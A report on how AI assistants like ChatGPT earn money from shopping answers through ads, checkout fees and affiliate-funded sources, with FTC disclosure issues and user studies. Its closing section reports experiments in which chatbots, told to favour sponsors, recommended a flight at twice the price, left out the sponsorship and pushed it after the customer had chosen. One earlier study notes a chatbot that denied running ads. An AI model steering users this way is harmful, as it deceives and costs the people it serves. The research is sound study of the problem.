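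If the chatbot's maker has never discussed payment, its position looks more like Lenovo's. But Lenovo's customers had bought a laptop without asking for advice, while the chatbot's user asked which air fryer to buy and got an answer with reasons. "The Crispo 4 is the best choice for two people" suggests that the chatbot picked it because it suits two people. If a sales commission decided the choice, even accurate praise is a half-truth, and the FTC could charge deception within the limits Ohlhausen set. The FTC might still need a survey to show that users assume the chatbot's recommendations are unpaid.

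The case against a company that doesn't disclose its commission is weaker if the commission didn't affect the recommendation. The recommendation is then honest, and the only thing the user doesn't know is that $4.45 of her $89 goes to the chatbot's maker. The Endorsement Guides still favour disclosure, but the maker could call its silence a pure omission. The FTC would then have to show a substantial injury to someone who got the same air fryer at the same price. Brave's referral code is even closer to a pure omission, because the browser had not recommended anything.

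These differences give companies a reason not to promise that their recommendations are independent. A company that takes payment for recommendations without making that promise can argue about what its users expected, whereas breaking the promise would give the FTC an easy case. A specific duty to disclose payment would remove the advantage of staying silent, because it would apply whether or not the company had advertised its answers as impartial.

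Evidence of paid recommendations may be harder to find in an AI assistant than it was at LendEDU, where executives haggled over ranking positions by email. An assistant's maker could have its software weigh expected commission alongside price, reviews and delivery time, without ever selling a position. No contract would then mention a particular product, and no employee would decide to favour it. To show that payment mattered, the FTC would probably have to compare the assistant's answers with and without the commission data, which would require the company's records or cooperation.

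## How AI assistants earn money from product recommendations

A company that runs an AI assistant can earn money from a shopping question by selling an ad next to the answer, or by charging the shop a fee when the user buys. OpenAI has tried both in ChatGPT and says neither affects which products ChatGPT recommends. Even when the AI company earns nothing, the websites the answer draws on may earn affiliate commissions.

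### Ads in ChatGPT

On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. About six weeks earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees to postpone advertising and focus on improving the chatbot, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. The US test began on 9 February.

According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT shows ads to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, but not to people on other plans such as Plus and Pro. Free users can opt out, but then get fewer messages a day. OpenAI says it does not show ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics, or to users who say they are under 18 or whom its software predicts to be under 18.

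ChatGPT's ads appear below its answers. NAI's *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, a guide from an advertising industry body, includes a May 2026 screenshot of a Volkswagen ad there. OpenAI's system chooses an ad by comparing the available ads with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past responses to ads. Someone researching recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. An ad can also relate to an earlier question in the same session, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI renames ChatGPT's Sponsored ad label to a more prominent Ad tag* (2026), so it may have little to do with the answer above it. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but cannot read the conversations.

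OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 31 August, put the company's ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. It had tens of thousands of advertisers and offered ads in more than 40 countries. In September, OpenAI opened the system to Amazon's advertisers, according to Hale (2026) in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*. An integration for Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, followed a week later. It lets merchants connect their shops and advertise in ChatGPT in the US, according to Nichols (2026) in *Shopify becomes OpenAI's first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration*.

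How often users see an ad depends on what they ask. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) found ads in about 13 percent of more than 400,000 ChatGPT responses, but in only 6.7 percent of those about games. Robinson works for Evertune, a marketing company that chose the categories of prompts, so the average for ordinary users could be quite different.

In most campaigns, advertisers now either pay OpenAI for each click or bid for an outcome, such as a sale. They can also install code on their sites that reports purchases to OpenAI. This makes the ads somewhat more like affiliate links, because OpenAI's income depends more on what users do after seeing an ad.

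#### From "Sponsored" to "Ad"

OpenAI originally labeled ChatGPT ads "Sponsored" at the top left of the ad box. By the start of July 2026, it had changed the label to "Ad" and moved it to the right side of each ad. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label* confirmed the change by checking ChatGPT.

Under the FTC's advice, the label's new word is at least as good as the old one, but its new position is worse. The FTC's 2013 letters to search engines favoured labels in front of an ad or at its upper left. English speakers read from left to right, so they may read the ad before they reach the label. Shopifreaks considers the new label more prominent, which might make up for this. OpenAI is not known to have published figures on how many users notice either version.

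OpenAI has kept changing its ad format. In June it told advertisers that it was testing several ads in one placement, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Multi-Advertiser Placements & Ads Manager Updates* (2026). It prices these ads by a second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly what the runner-up bid. In August it tested descriptive headings above the ads. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads With AI Descriptive Heading* (2026) assumes that AI writes the headings. If so, part of the ad may read like ChatGPT's own prose, and users would depend more on the label to tell the ad from the answer.

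### What OpenAI promises about the answers

OpenAI's main promise is that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It made the promise in January, repeated it when the test began, and used almost the same words in August. According to NAI, OpenAI says that separate processes write the answer and serve the ad. A manufacturer that buys an ad for its air fryer should therefore get a box below the answer, but the answer itself should not favor the air fryer because of the ad.

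There is little independent evidence on whether buying an ad also buys a place in an AI answer. SE Ranking, which sells search marketing tools, studied 50,006 commercial prompts and found that 3.63 percent of the companies advertising beside an answer were among its cited sources. Something Inc., a marketing firm that summarised the study, concludes that buying an ad does not influence citations. The low figure is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because it does not show how often the same companies would have been cited if they had not advertised. A company can also appear in an answer without being one of its sources. A better test would compare a seller's place in the answers before and after it starts buying ads.

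#### Senator Markey's questions

US Senator Edward Markey questioned the plan six days after OpenAI announced it. In a letter to Altman, Markey (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI would label the ads and keep them below the answers, but he worried that a chatbot could later mix advertising into a conversation without the user recognising it. Some users treat chatbots as companions, and he thought companies might exploit that attachment to sell things.

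A manufacturer could pay an AI company to train its model more heavily on material about the manufacturer's products, and the model might then favour those products without showing an ad. Markey asked whether OpenAI had made or planned any such agreement, and what it would tell users if a commercial relationship influenced an answer.

Senator Markey's office says he sent letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI. He asked OpenAI and Anthropic to reply by 12 February. None of the seven companies is known to have published a reply.

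In its post of 9 February, OpenAI nonetheless answered some of Markey's questions. It confirmed that free users can opt out and that past chats help determine which ads they see. Conversations about health carry no ads, but OpenAI did not say in the post whether they can affect the ads in later conversations, an effect Markey had called predictable. It also did not mention agreements about training.

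There is no evidence that OpenAI has sold influence over training. Read narrowly, its promise about ads would not forbid such a sale, because a payment for training is not an ad. OpenAI has also promised more broadly that ChatGPT's answers will always remain "independent and unbiased". That wording is closer to LendEDU's claim of complete objectivity, and it would be hard to reconcile with any payment that changed an answer.

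OpenAI has promised to keep ads separate from unpaid content in ChatGPT, but that may become harder as the ads develop. In August it said it would explore ways for businesses to interact with users "in more native ways in ChatGPT". This may only mean features that run inside the app, but it could also mean native advertising, which works by blending in with unpaid content. Separation matters because people often miss ads inside a chatbot's answer, according to experiments such as the one described in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026).

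### Fees on purchases

Before it sold ads, OpenAI tried earning money from purchases. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) introduced Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025, initially for US users buying from Etsy sellers. A purchase worked as follows:

1. The user asked a shopping question, and ChatGPT showed products from across the web.
2. If a product supported Instant Checkout, she could press "Buy" and confirm the delivery and payment details without leaving the chat.
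3. ChatGPT sent the order to the shop, which took the payment and delivered the goods.
4. The shop paid OpenAI a fee.

OpenAI described the fee only as "small". For Shopify merchants it was 4 percent of the sale, according to a report by The Information summarised in The Keyword's *Shopify merchants to pay 4% fee for ChatGPT checkout sales*. eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI would refund the fee if the customer returned the product. A 4 percent fee on the $89 Crispo 4, the air fryer invented for the earlier example, would have earned OpenAI $3.56.

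MediaPost's *ChatGPT Instant Checkout To Make Attribution Easier* notes that some people called Instant Checkout an affiliate programme. Economically it is much the same, since the shop pays only when a sale follows. The technical difference is that ChatGPT passes the order directly to the shop, so the shop knows where the sale came from without a referral code or cookie.

#### Did the fee affect the ranking?

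OpenAI said the fee did not raise prices or influence product results, which it called "organic and unsponsored, ranked purely on relevance to the user". In the same announcement, it said ChatGPT ranks merchants selling the same product by factors including price, availability, quality and "whether Instant Checkout is enabled".

These statements can both be true if one is about choosing a product and the other about choosing a shop. Suppose two shops sell the Crispo 4 for $89, with equal service, but only one offers Instant Checkout. ChatGPT might pick the Crispo 4 on its merits and then list the shop with Instant Checkout first. OpenAI would earn $3.56 if the user bought from that shop and nothing if she bought from the other.

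OpenAI says it ranks merchants this way to improve the user's experience. Some shoppers surely prefer to buy in one step, but the shops that offered this were also the ones that paid, so an outsider could not tell whether the convenience or the payment moved a shop up the list. The shopper would lose little if the prices were equal. The ranking would matter more if a shop without one-step buying were slightly cheaper or had a better returns policy, because OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each factor.

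The announcement disclosed the fee but not its size. It also didn't promise a notice beside the "Buy" button, where someone who hadn't read the announcement would need one.

#### The retreat from Instant Checkout

Few shops took part. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that in March 2026 Shopify's president said only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT. On 24 March, OpenAI said in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough and that merchants could use their own checkouts instead. OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*.

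OpenAI now concentrates on helping people find products. Retailers such as Target and Best Buy send it their catalogues, and Walmart has an app inside ChatGPT where customers can link their accounts and pay. The March post does not mention a fee for either arrangement.

In November, OpenAI returned to payments with a different product, ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its AI agents buy things for users who approve the purchase, starting with US subscribers to the Pro plan (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Owen (2026), citing a CNBC report in *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue*, writes that OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases "to start". If OpenAI later adds a fee, the question of ranking will return and matter more, because users who let an agent shop as well as pay may see only the shop it chose.

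### Has an assistant added its own referral code?

There is no known documented case of an AI assistant adding its own referral code to a link, as Brave's browser did in 2020. The same appears true of AI browsers, though that is less certain. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, a journal paper on the shopping links that ChatGPT began providing in August 2024, describes those links as "fully organic and not advertiser driven" at the time of the study.

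The absence of an affiliate code in an assistant's links is only modest reassurance that the company earns nothing from its recommendations. Anyone can copy a link from an answer and look for a code, much as Brave's users did, but a link can also pass through an intermediate address that adds the code after the click. A company that charges shops through its own checkout does not need a code at all. For example, inspecting every link in ChatGPT in late 2025 would not have revealed the Instant Checkout fee.

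### How other assistants compare

Public information on the other assistants is less complete, and some of it is nearly a year old. The table gives dates for the entries most likely to have changed.

| Assistant | Ads | Fee on purchases | Label | Promise about answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers on the free and Go plans | 4 percent reported for Instant Checkout; none for Wallet at launch | "Ad" | Ads do not influence answers |
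| Google | In AI search summaries since 2024; in December 2025 it denied a report that Gemini would get ads in 2026 | None known | "Sponsored" in search | Unclear |
| Microsoft Copilot | Since 2023, when it was called Bing Chat | Unclear | "Sponsored" | Unclear |
| Perplexity | Tested sponsored follow-up questions from late 2024; reportedly moved away from ads in early 2026 | Unclear | "Sponsored" | Sponsors do not write or edit answers (2024) |
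| Meta AI | None reported in the chat as of January 2026, but chats help select ads on Facebook and Instagram | None known | No ads in the chat to label | Unclear |
| Claude | None | None known | No ads to label | Advertisers do not influence answers (February 2026) |

Google and Microsoft also planned to let people buy Shopify merchants' goods through their assistants from 26 January 2026, according to The Keyword. The Keyword's *OpenAI drops plan for direct checkout inside ChatGPT* explains that purchases through Google's system usually go through the merchant's own checkout. This doesn't rule out a commission, since ordinary affiliate links also lead to the merchant's checkout.

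Two of the rows describe payments that a promise about answers would not rule out. A brand that sponsored a follow-up question on Perplexity paid to have people ask about its product, so even an unpaid answer could keep the user's attention on that brand. Meta can profit from a conversation about air fryers by showing the user an ad on Instagram later, even if the chat itself has none. A label inside the chat would not cover that ad, and the user may never connect it to the conversation.

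Anthropic, which makes Claude, has used the absence of ads as a selling point. It mocked ChatGPT's ads in a Super Bowl commercial, and *OpenAI criticised as ads arrive in ChatGPT* (Williams, 2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher resigned over them the same week. AESOP Academy (2026), an educational site, explains the split between the two companies by noting that Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and so can more easily do without ads. Anthropic's promise is the simplest to check, since a single ad in Claude would break it. But Anthropic could reverse this business decision, as OpenAI did when it overcame its hesitation about advertising.

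### Reviews that lose their disclosures

An assistant that carries no ads and charges no fees can still pass on recommendations that someone had a financial reason to make. Suppose a review site ranks the Crispo 4 first among ten air fryers. The site earns commissions through its links and discloses this at the top of the page, as the FTC's Endorsement Guides require. An assistant reads the review and recommends the Crispo 4, citing the site but not mentioning the commissions. The user will see the disclosure only if she clicks through to the review.

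If commissions influenced the review site's ranking, the assistant has repeated the result without the site's warning about them. The assistant's maker can still truthfully say that nobody paid it for the answer. The review site may also lose income, because a user who goes straight from the assistant to the shop never clicks the affiliate link that pays for the testing.

The most detailed figures on this come from GetCited, a Berlin agency. GetCited and its partner DataPulse Research wrote 3,334 English questions, such as "which payroll software should I choose?", about 748 kinds of products and services (Rijo, 2026, *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*). In April 2026 an analytics company put the questions to ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI Overviews, the AI summaries in Google Search. Software then checked each cited page for 22 signs of commercial content,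 including affiliate disclosures, partner notices and advertising labels.

The researchers could match 106,758 citations to a page they had scanned. Of these, 25.4 percent led to a page with a disclosed commercial interest, usually an affiliate disclosure. About 86 percent of the answers cited at least one such page.

| Tool | Citations to commercial pages | Answers citing at least one | Answers based mostly on them |
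|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 31.1% | 89% | 17% |
| Google AI Overviews | 23.6% | 77% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 22.5% | 91% | 5% |

The 86 percent is less alarming than it sounds. ChatGPT cited an average of 19 pages per answer, so even a fairly low share of commercial pages means about four in each answer. One affiliate-funded review among 19 sources may have had no effect on the recommendation. The last column better shows how much the answers depend on such pages, and ChatGPT has the lowest figure there. The study also left out the 16.9 percent of ChatGPT answers for which it could match no source. If none of those relied on a commercial page, ChatGPT's 91 percent would fall to about 76.

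GetCited benefits from publicizing this result because it sells the placement of comparison articles on media sites so that assistants will recommend its clients. The agency did publish several facts that weaken its headline. Counting each page once, instead of every time an assistant cited it, lowers the share from 25.4 to 20.5 percent. The software also wrongly flagged some pages as advertising because of phrases such as "employer-sponsored plans", and it could not detect commercial pages that carried no readable disclosure. The true share is therefore uncertain, but these problems don't undermine the finding that assistants often rely on affiliate-funded reviews.

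A study by Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations teams, seems to contradict this. It found that 99 percent of the links AI tools cite come from non-paid sources, according to MediaPost's *The AI Media Arena*. The two studies probably count different things. A magazine's air fryer review could count as non-paid journalism because no manufacturer bought the space, even if the magazine earns a commission on every sale. GetCited found advertising labels on only 1.8 percent of citations, close to Muck Rack's 1 percent for paid sources.

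Assistants could include reviews' affiliate disclosures in their answers. GetCited's software recognised such disclosures with a precision above 95 percent, so an AI company could probably do the same when its assistant reads a page. The assistant might then tell the user that three of the five reviews it relied on earn commissions from shops. The user would get the same warning as the reviews' own readers, but would still not know whether the money had affected the reviews.

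It would not help where the original page discloses nothing. Minuttia × Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* covers 18,084 questions about software, put to Google Search and five AI tools, including Claude. Between 34 and 47 percent of the "best of" lists among the cited pages were self-promotional, meaning a software company had published a list featuring its own product. The company ranked its own product first in 87 percent of these lists, and only 16 percent clearly disclosed the connection.

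## Experiments on whether people notice ads in chatbot answers

In the 2012 survey that FTC staff cited to search engines, web users missed the ads about half the time. Researchers have since run similar tests with chatbots. In most of them, the ad was inside the answer, where it is probably harder to spot than in the labelled boxes that ChatGPT shows below its answers.

Native ads on news sites had already proved hard to recognise, even with labels. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed 242 adults a news page with an ad written as an article, and varied the wording and position of its label. Only 17 (7 percent) recognised the article as advertising. The words "advertising" and "sponsored" worked better than vaguer labels, and a label in the middle or at the bottom of the page worked better than one at the top.

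### A chatbot that worked products into its answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Ads that Talk Back*, built a chatbot that advertised products in its own prose. Its software did four things when a user sent a message:

1. It assigned the message to a topic, such as travel, and picked a product to go with that topic.
2. It built a profile of the user from the conversation, including guesses about age, occupation and personality.
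3. It checked whether the product was relevant to the request.
4. It told the language model to answer the request and mention the product favourably, in a way that suited the user.

Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, might get one that recommended a particular calorie-tracking app. No brand had paid to be recommended.

The researchers recruited people in the US and told them the study was about chatbots' personalities. The final sample was 179 people, who used a chatbot for tasks such as planning an event and drafting a cover letter. The chatbot showed them no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads, and ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, which made six groups of about 30. The label was a blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of any answer with an ad. Clicking it opened a pop-up that listed the advertised products and explained why the user was seeing them.

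In the groups shown ads, between 67 and 88 percent of people noticed that the chatbot mentioned products or brands, but fewer realised that these mentions were ads. Some assumed the chatbot had named LinkedIn or Coursera because they were popular and trustworthy. That was a reasonable guess, since a chatbot with no advertisers might well have named them too.

In the groups with labels, 31 people noticed the "Sponsored" link and 29 did not. With so few people, the true share could easily be 13 percentage points higher or lower. Only four clicked the link, or two according to Tang and colleagues' slides on the study. About 18 participants instead brought up the ads with the chatbot, often asking it to leave them out. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. If a commercial assistant gave that answer while running ads, its maker would be in much the same position as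 LendEDU.

#### How people rated the answers

People who got unlabelled ads from GPT-4o gave the chatbot higher marks for credibility and helpfulness than people who got no ads. Some mistook the product links for references. Tang and Shin add that users found the answers with ads friendlier. But in standard tests of a smaller model, adding ads slightly lowered its scores for general knowledge and coding and made little difference on four other tests. An AI judge also gave the answers with ads lower marks in every category.

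The label lowered GPT-4o's ratings on every part of the questionnaire, though its answers still scored above the ad-free ones for helpfulness and credibility. The label also reduced people's trust in the chatbot, their opinion of the products and their willingness to follow its suggestions. An AI company therefore has a commercial reason to make its labels easy to overlook.

The groups were too small to compare ratings precisely. The chatbot also advertised whenever a product was even remotely relevant, about eight times per conversation. Tang and colleagues point out that a commercial chatbot with fewer ads might annoy people less, but that its ads might be even harder to recognise.

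### Whether a label changes what people choose

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The readers believed they would receive the book they picked, whereas Tang's participants did not have to choose a product. The software displayed books and randomly designated one in five of them as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

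Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards the researchers asked whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. The table's last column shows the average share of a participant's guesses that were correct, counting anyone who noticed no favouritism as zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
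|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels roughly doubled the identification score but lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against labels than it seems, because the researchers planned their samples to detect differences of about 10 points. A rough calculation from their published margins of error puts the true effect between a 12-point reduction and a 1-point increase. They also recruited the people who saw labels about two weeks after those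 who did not, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Even participants who had read a warning and seen the labels throughout achieved an identification score of only 35.1 percent, the highest anyone achieved. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the word "Sponsored" without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. The models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. After the experiment, the researchers revealed which books they had promoted and let participants swap their book for $1. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points whether or not they had seen labels, so the labels had apparently not told people everything they wanted to know.

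Ignoring the label may also have been sensible. The chatbot searched for the five books that best matched a request, and one was chosen at random to be sponsored, so the sponsored book was usually about as suitable as the others. People might pay more attention to a label on an $89 air fryer or a loan, where a poor recommendation costs them more.

### Warnings about what the chatbot is trying to do

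The label "Sponsored" tells users that someone has paid, but not that the chatbot is trying to persuade them. Two experiments outside advertising tested more explicit warnings. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive in conversations about public policy. About 1,500 people each saw this disclosure, a plain AI label or no label before chatting. The plain label gave them little new information, since 98 percent of those who saw no label knew they were talking to an AI.

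*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. Among 2,610 participants, a basic AI notice did not significantly change what they thought of the chatbot. Warnings about the flattery slightly reduced their trust, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's ratings vary), but the chatbot's advice influenced them about as much as before.

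The subject may explain the difference, since people often have opinions about public policy that they want to defend, while someone asking for advice or a new book may have no firm view. If so, shopping is closer to the advice and book cases, where the results were discouraging. A notice such as "our commission affected this choice" might still work better than "Sponsored", because the shopper would learn what is wrong with the advice, but none of these experiments tested a notice about commissions.

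The policy experiment also gives a reason to doubt what people say they noticed. Among participants who had seen no label, 29.5 percent said they remembered an AI label when asked. Tang's participants also reported from memory whether they had noticed the "Sponsored" link, so fewer than 31 may have actually noticed it.

### Ads inside the answer and ads below it

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied where people prefer to see an ad in a chatbot's answer. The researchers added a short ad to each answer in 258 conversations, placing it before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Each version appeared both with and without a "Sponsored" marker. Readers compared the versions in pairs and made 18,576 judgments on questions including which read more smoothly, which made the ad easier to notice and which they preferred overall.

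Labelling the ad changed the position people liked best from late in the answer to after it. Preference scores for each position imply that, leaving out ties, readers would choose "late" over "after" about 56 percent of the time when the ad had no label. With a label, they would choose "after" about 59 percent of the time. Readers also said they would be most likely to click a labelled ad if it came after the answer, so that position may suit advertisers as well.

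These results favour the arrangement OpenAI chose for ChatGPT, but they do not show whether people would recognise the ads. The readers knew they were comparing ads, and they tended to prefer positions where the ads were less visible. A company that chose its ad format by asking users which answer they liked best could end up hiding its ads. It could not safely rely on AI models for the testing either. When Ai and colleagues asked eight leading models to judge the same pairs, even the most consistent model changed about a quarter of its choices when the two versions swapped places.

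ChatGPT's ads should be easier to recognise than most of the ads in these experiments because, as NAI notes, they are visually distinct from the answer. Tang's finding that about half of users missed a "Sponsored" link is therefore a poor estimate of how many miss ChatGPT's ads. However, the 2012 searcher survey shows that people also overlook ads that are separate from the unpaid results.

The book experiment suggests that ads kept separate from a chatbot's answers would also have less influence. Listing sponsored books first had little effect compared with having the chatbot argue for them. The experiment did not include an ad box like the one below ChatGPT's answers, but if those answers are independent of advertisers, the box should sway far fewer people than the chatbot that promoted books.

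The experiments are more relevant to a chatbot that recommends the Crispo 4 air fryer because of an undisclosed commission. The recommendation is part of the answer, not in a separate box the user could ignore, so the user is much like the people whose chatbot promoted books without a label. Most of those people chose a sponsored book, and only 22.3 percent reported noticing any bias.

### Software that looks for ads

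Software might find ads that companies don't label and people miss. An ordinary ad blocker often recognises an ad by the web address it comes from, but an ad written into a chatbot's answer arrives with the rest of the text, so a detector has to recognise it from the wording.

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested seven ad detectors on answers from AI search tools, including Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. They trained the detectors on an existing collection in which AI models had inserted ads for products from sponsored search results into real answers. The collection's test set had 4,316 answers without ads and 1,904 with them.

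To test whether the detectors could find unfamiliar ads, the researchers made nine new versions of the test set. They had AI models rewrite the ads in four styles, each either open or subtle and appealing to emotion or reason. One group of models wrote all four styles, and a newer group wrote those four plus the original style. The products, questions and answers without ads stayed the same, so any drop in the number of ads found came from the new ads.

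| Detector | Ads found in the original test set | Lowest result on the nine new sets |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, word by word | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| BERT, word by word | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| MPNet, sentence pairs | 92.6% | 59.2% |
| Random forest | 91.4% | 43.0% |
| Support-vector machine | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The first five are language models trained to spot ads, either by classifying each word as part of an ad or not, or by checking whether each sentence follows naturally from the last. The other two are simpler statistical methods that need less computing power. The best detector performed almost as well after the change of style, while the random forest went from missing about one ad in eleven to more than half. Heineking and colleagues included the simpler methods because an ad blocker would ideally run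 on the user's own device, but these more practical detectors were the least reliable.

False alarms could be a larger problem in everyday use than in the test, where almost a third of the answers contained ads. The best detector wrongly flagged only about 10 of the 4,316 answers without ads, and the random forest about 230. If only 1 in 100 answers contained a hidden ad, then in 10,000 answers the best detector would find nearly all 100 ads and raise about 23 false alarms, which users could probably tolerate. The random forest would find 91 ads in the familiar style and raise about 530 false alarms, so most of its warnings would be wrong.

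A detector that replaced labels would also have to mark which words in an answer are part of an ad. Marking the words was harder than deciding whether an answer contained an ad. On a scale where 1 means finding every part of every ad and marking nothing else, the best detector scored 0.80 on the original test set and 0.69 on the hardest new one.

Even an excellent detector of this kind recognises promotional writing and can't tell whether anyone paid for it. It might flag sincere praise for a good air fryer and miss a neutral sentence that a manufacturer had paid for. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that the evidence for automatic detection covers ad text inserted into an answer, not subtler influence on how the answer presents the options. If a commission led the chatbot to pick the Crispo 4 and leave out a better air fryer, the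 answer might contain no inserted ad text.

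## Experiments on whether models favour the sponsor over the user

The company that runs a chatbot can steer it through the system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before the user's message and the user normally doesn't see. In the book experiment, the system prompt told chatbots outright to promote sponsored books. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models milder instructions that left some room to refuse, to see how often they would favour a sponsor at the user's expense.

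### A flight at twice the price

Each model acted as the assistant on a flight-booking website. The researchers picked three airlines at random and named them as sponsors in the system prompt. They tested three versions of the prompt. One asked the model to "prioritize displaying" the sponsors' flights, another asked it to "guide customers towards purchasing" them, and the third said that company guidelines recommended favouring them. All three produced similar results.

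A customer then asked for a same-day flight from New York to Mumbai. The model had to suggest one of two economy flights with similar schedules. The sponsor's flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other airline's cost $500 to $699. The model also received a detail about the customer, such as a job as a neurosurgeon or a fast-food worker.

Suppose the sponsor, Lufthansa, charges $1,350 for a flight and KLM charges $600. In the experiment's timetable, both flights make one stop and land within 20 minutes of each other, so a customer who takes Lufthansa pays $750 more for much the same trip. If the website's commission is 10 percent, it earns $135, or 18 cents for each extra dollar the customer spends. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsor 83 percent of the time, so customers who always followed its advice would overpay by about $620 on average. They would overpay by $375 with OpenAI's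 GPT-5.1, which recommended the sponsor half the time, and by $210 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which did so 28 percent of the time.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsor more than half the time. Claude almost never did when it reasoned at length before answering, so its overall average implies that it recommended the sponsor more than half the time when it answered directly.

The models also recommended the sponsor more often to customers who seemed wealthier, averaging 64 percent for those with well-paid jobs and 49 percent for those in harder circumstances. Reasoning before answering widened this gap, mainly by raising the rate for the better-off. A neurosurgeon can more easily afford the extra $750, but she gets no more for it than anyone else. She also would not learn from a "Sponsored" label that the assistant might have given a warehouse worker different advice.

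#### Customer's money against company's money

In a further test, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the website would earn. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsor = *α* − *β*(*d*/*w*) + *γk*

Log-odds express a probability on a scale where 0 means 50 percent and higher numbers mean a greater chance. The extra cost of the sponsor's flight is *d*, the customer's wealth is *w* and the commission in dollars is *k*. The model's general tendency to pick the sponsor is *α*, while *β* and *γ* measure how much it responds to the customer's loss and the company's gain. In the Lufthansa example, the extra $750 is 15 percent of a customer's wealth if they have $5,000, but less than 0.4 percent if they have $200,000. The commission is $13.50 at 1 percent and $270 at 20 percent.

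The customer's wealth affected most models' recommendations more strongly and consistently than the commission did. Even so, the models on average recommended the more expensive ticket 21 percent of the time when the customer could afford only the cheaper one, and 32 percent of the time when she could afford neither.

The models therefore seem to have favoured sponsors because the system prompt suggested it, not to maximise revenue. If so, a small commission could distort advice as much as a large one, and users could not judge from its size how much it had affected the recommendation.

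The models behaved very differently under the same instructions, which partly supports Wu and colleagues' view that the results show each model's default balance between user and company. But AI companies train models to follow system prompts, and "guide customers towards purchasing" is a fairly strong hint. A high rate of sponsored recommendations may therefore reflect obedience to the website as much as indifference to the customer. When the researchers added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests, many models recommended the sponsor less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often over 90 percent of the time. A company can't assume that telling a model to put users first will cancel out a sponsorship instruction.

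### When the customer has already chosen

In the second experiment, the customer asked to book the cheaper flight by name, much as Brave's users typed the address they wanted. Wu and colleagues counted how often the model mentioned the sponsor's flight anyway, and recorded what it left out when it did. The table shows their results, averaged across customers and reasoning settings. The last two columns cover only the answers that mentioned the sponsor's flight.

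| Model | Recommended the dearer flight (first experiment) | Brought up the sponsor's flight unasked | Did not disclose the sponsorship | Left out the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 70% | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 74% | 98% | 0% |

Claude's 74 percent figure is uncertain because Wu and colleagues elsewhere give rates of 28 percent for poorer customers and 50 percent for richer ones. Across all the models, 65 percent of answers that mentioned the sponsor's flight left out the sponsorship, and 21 percent left out the price. The researchers found no false statements about either flight.

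Mentioning an alternative can help a customer if the flight is better, but this one cost roughly twice as much, and some models also praised it. Grok described it more favourably than the flight the customer had asked for in at least 93 percent of cases, while Claude did so in at most 4 percent.

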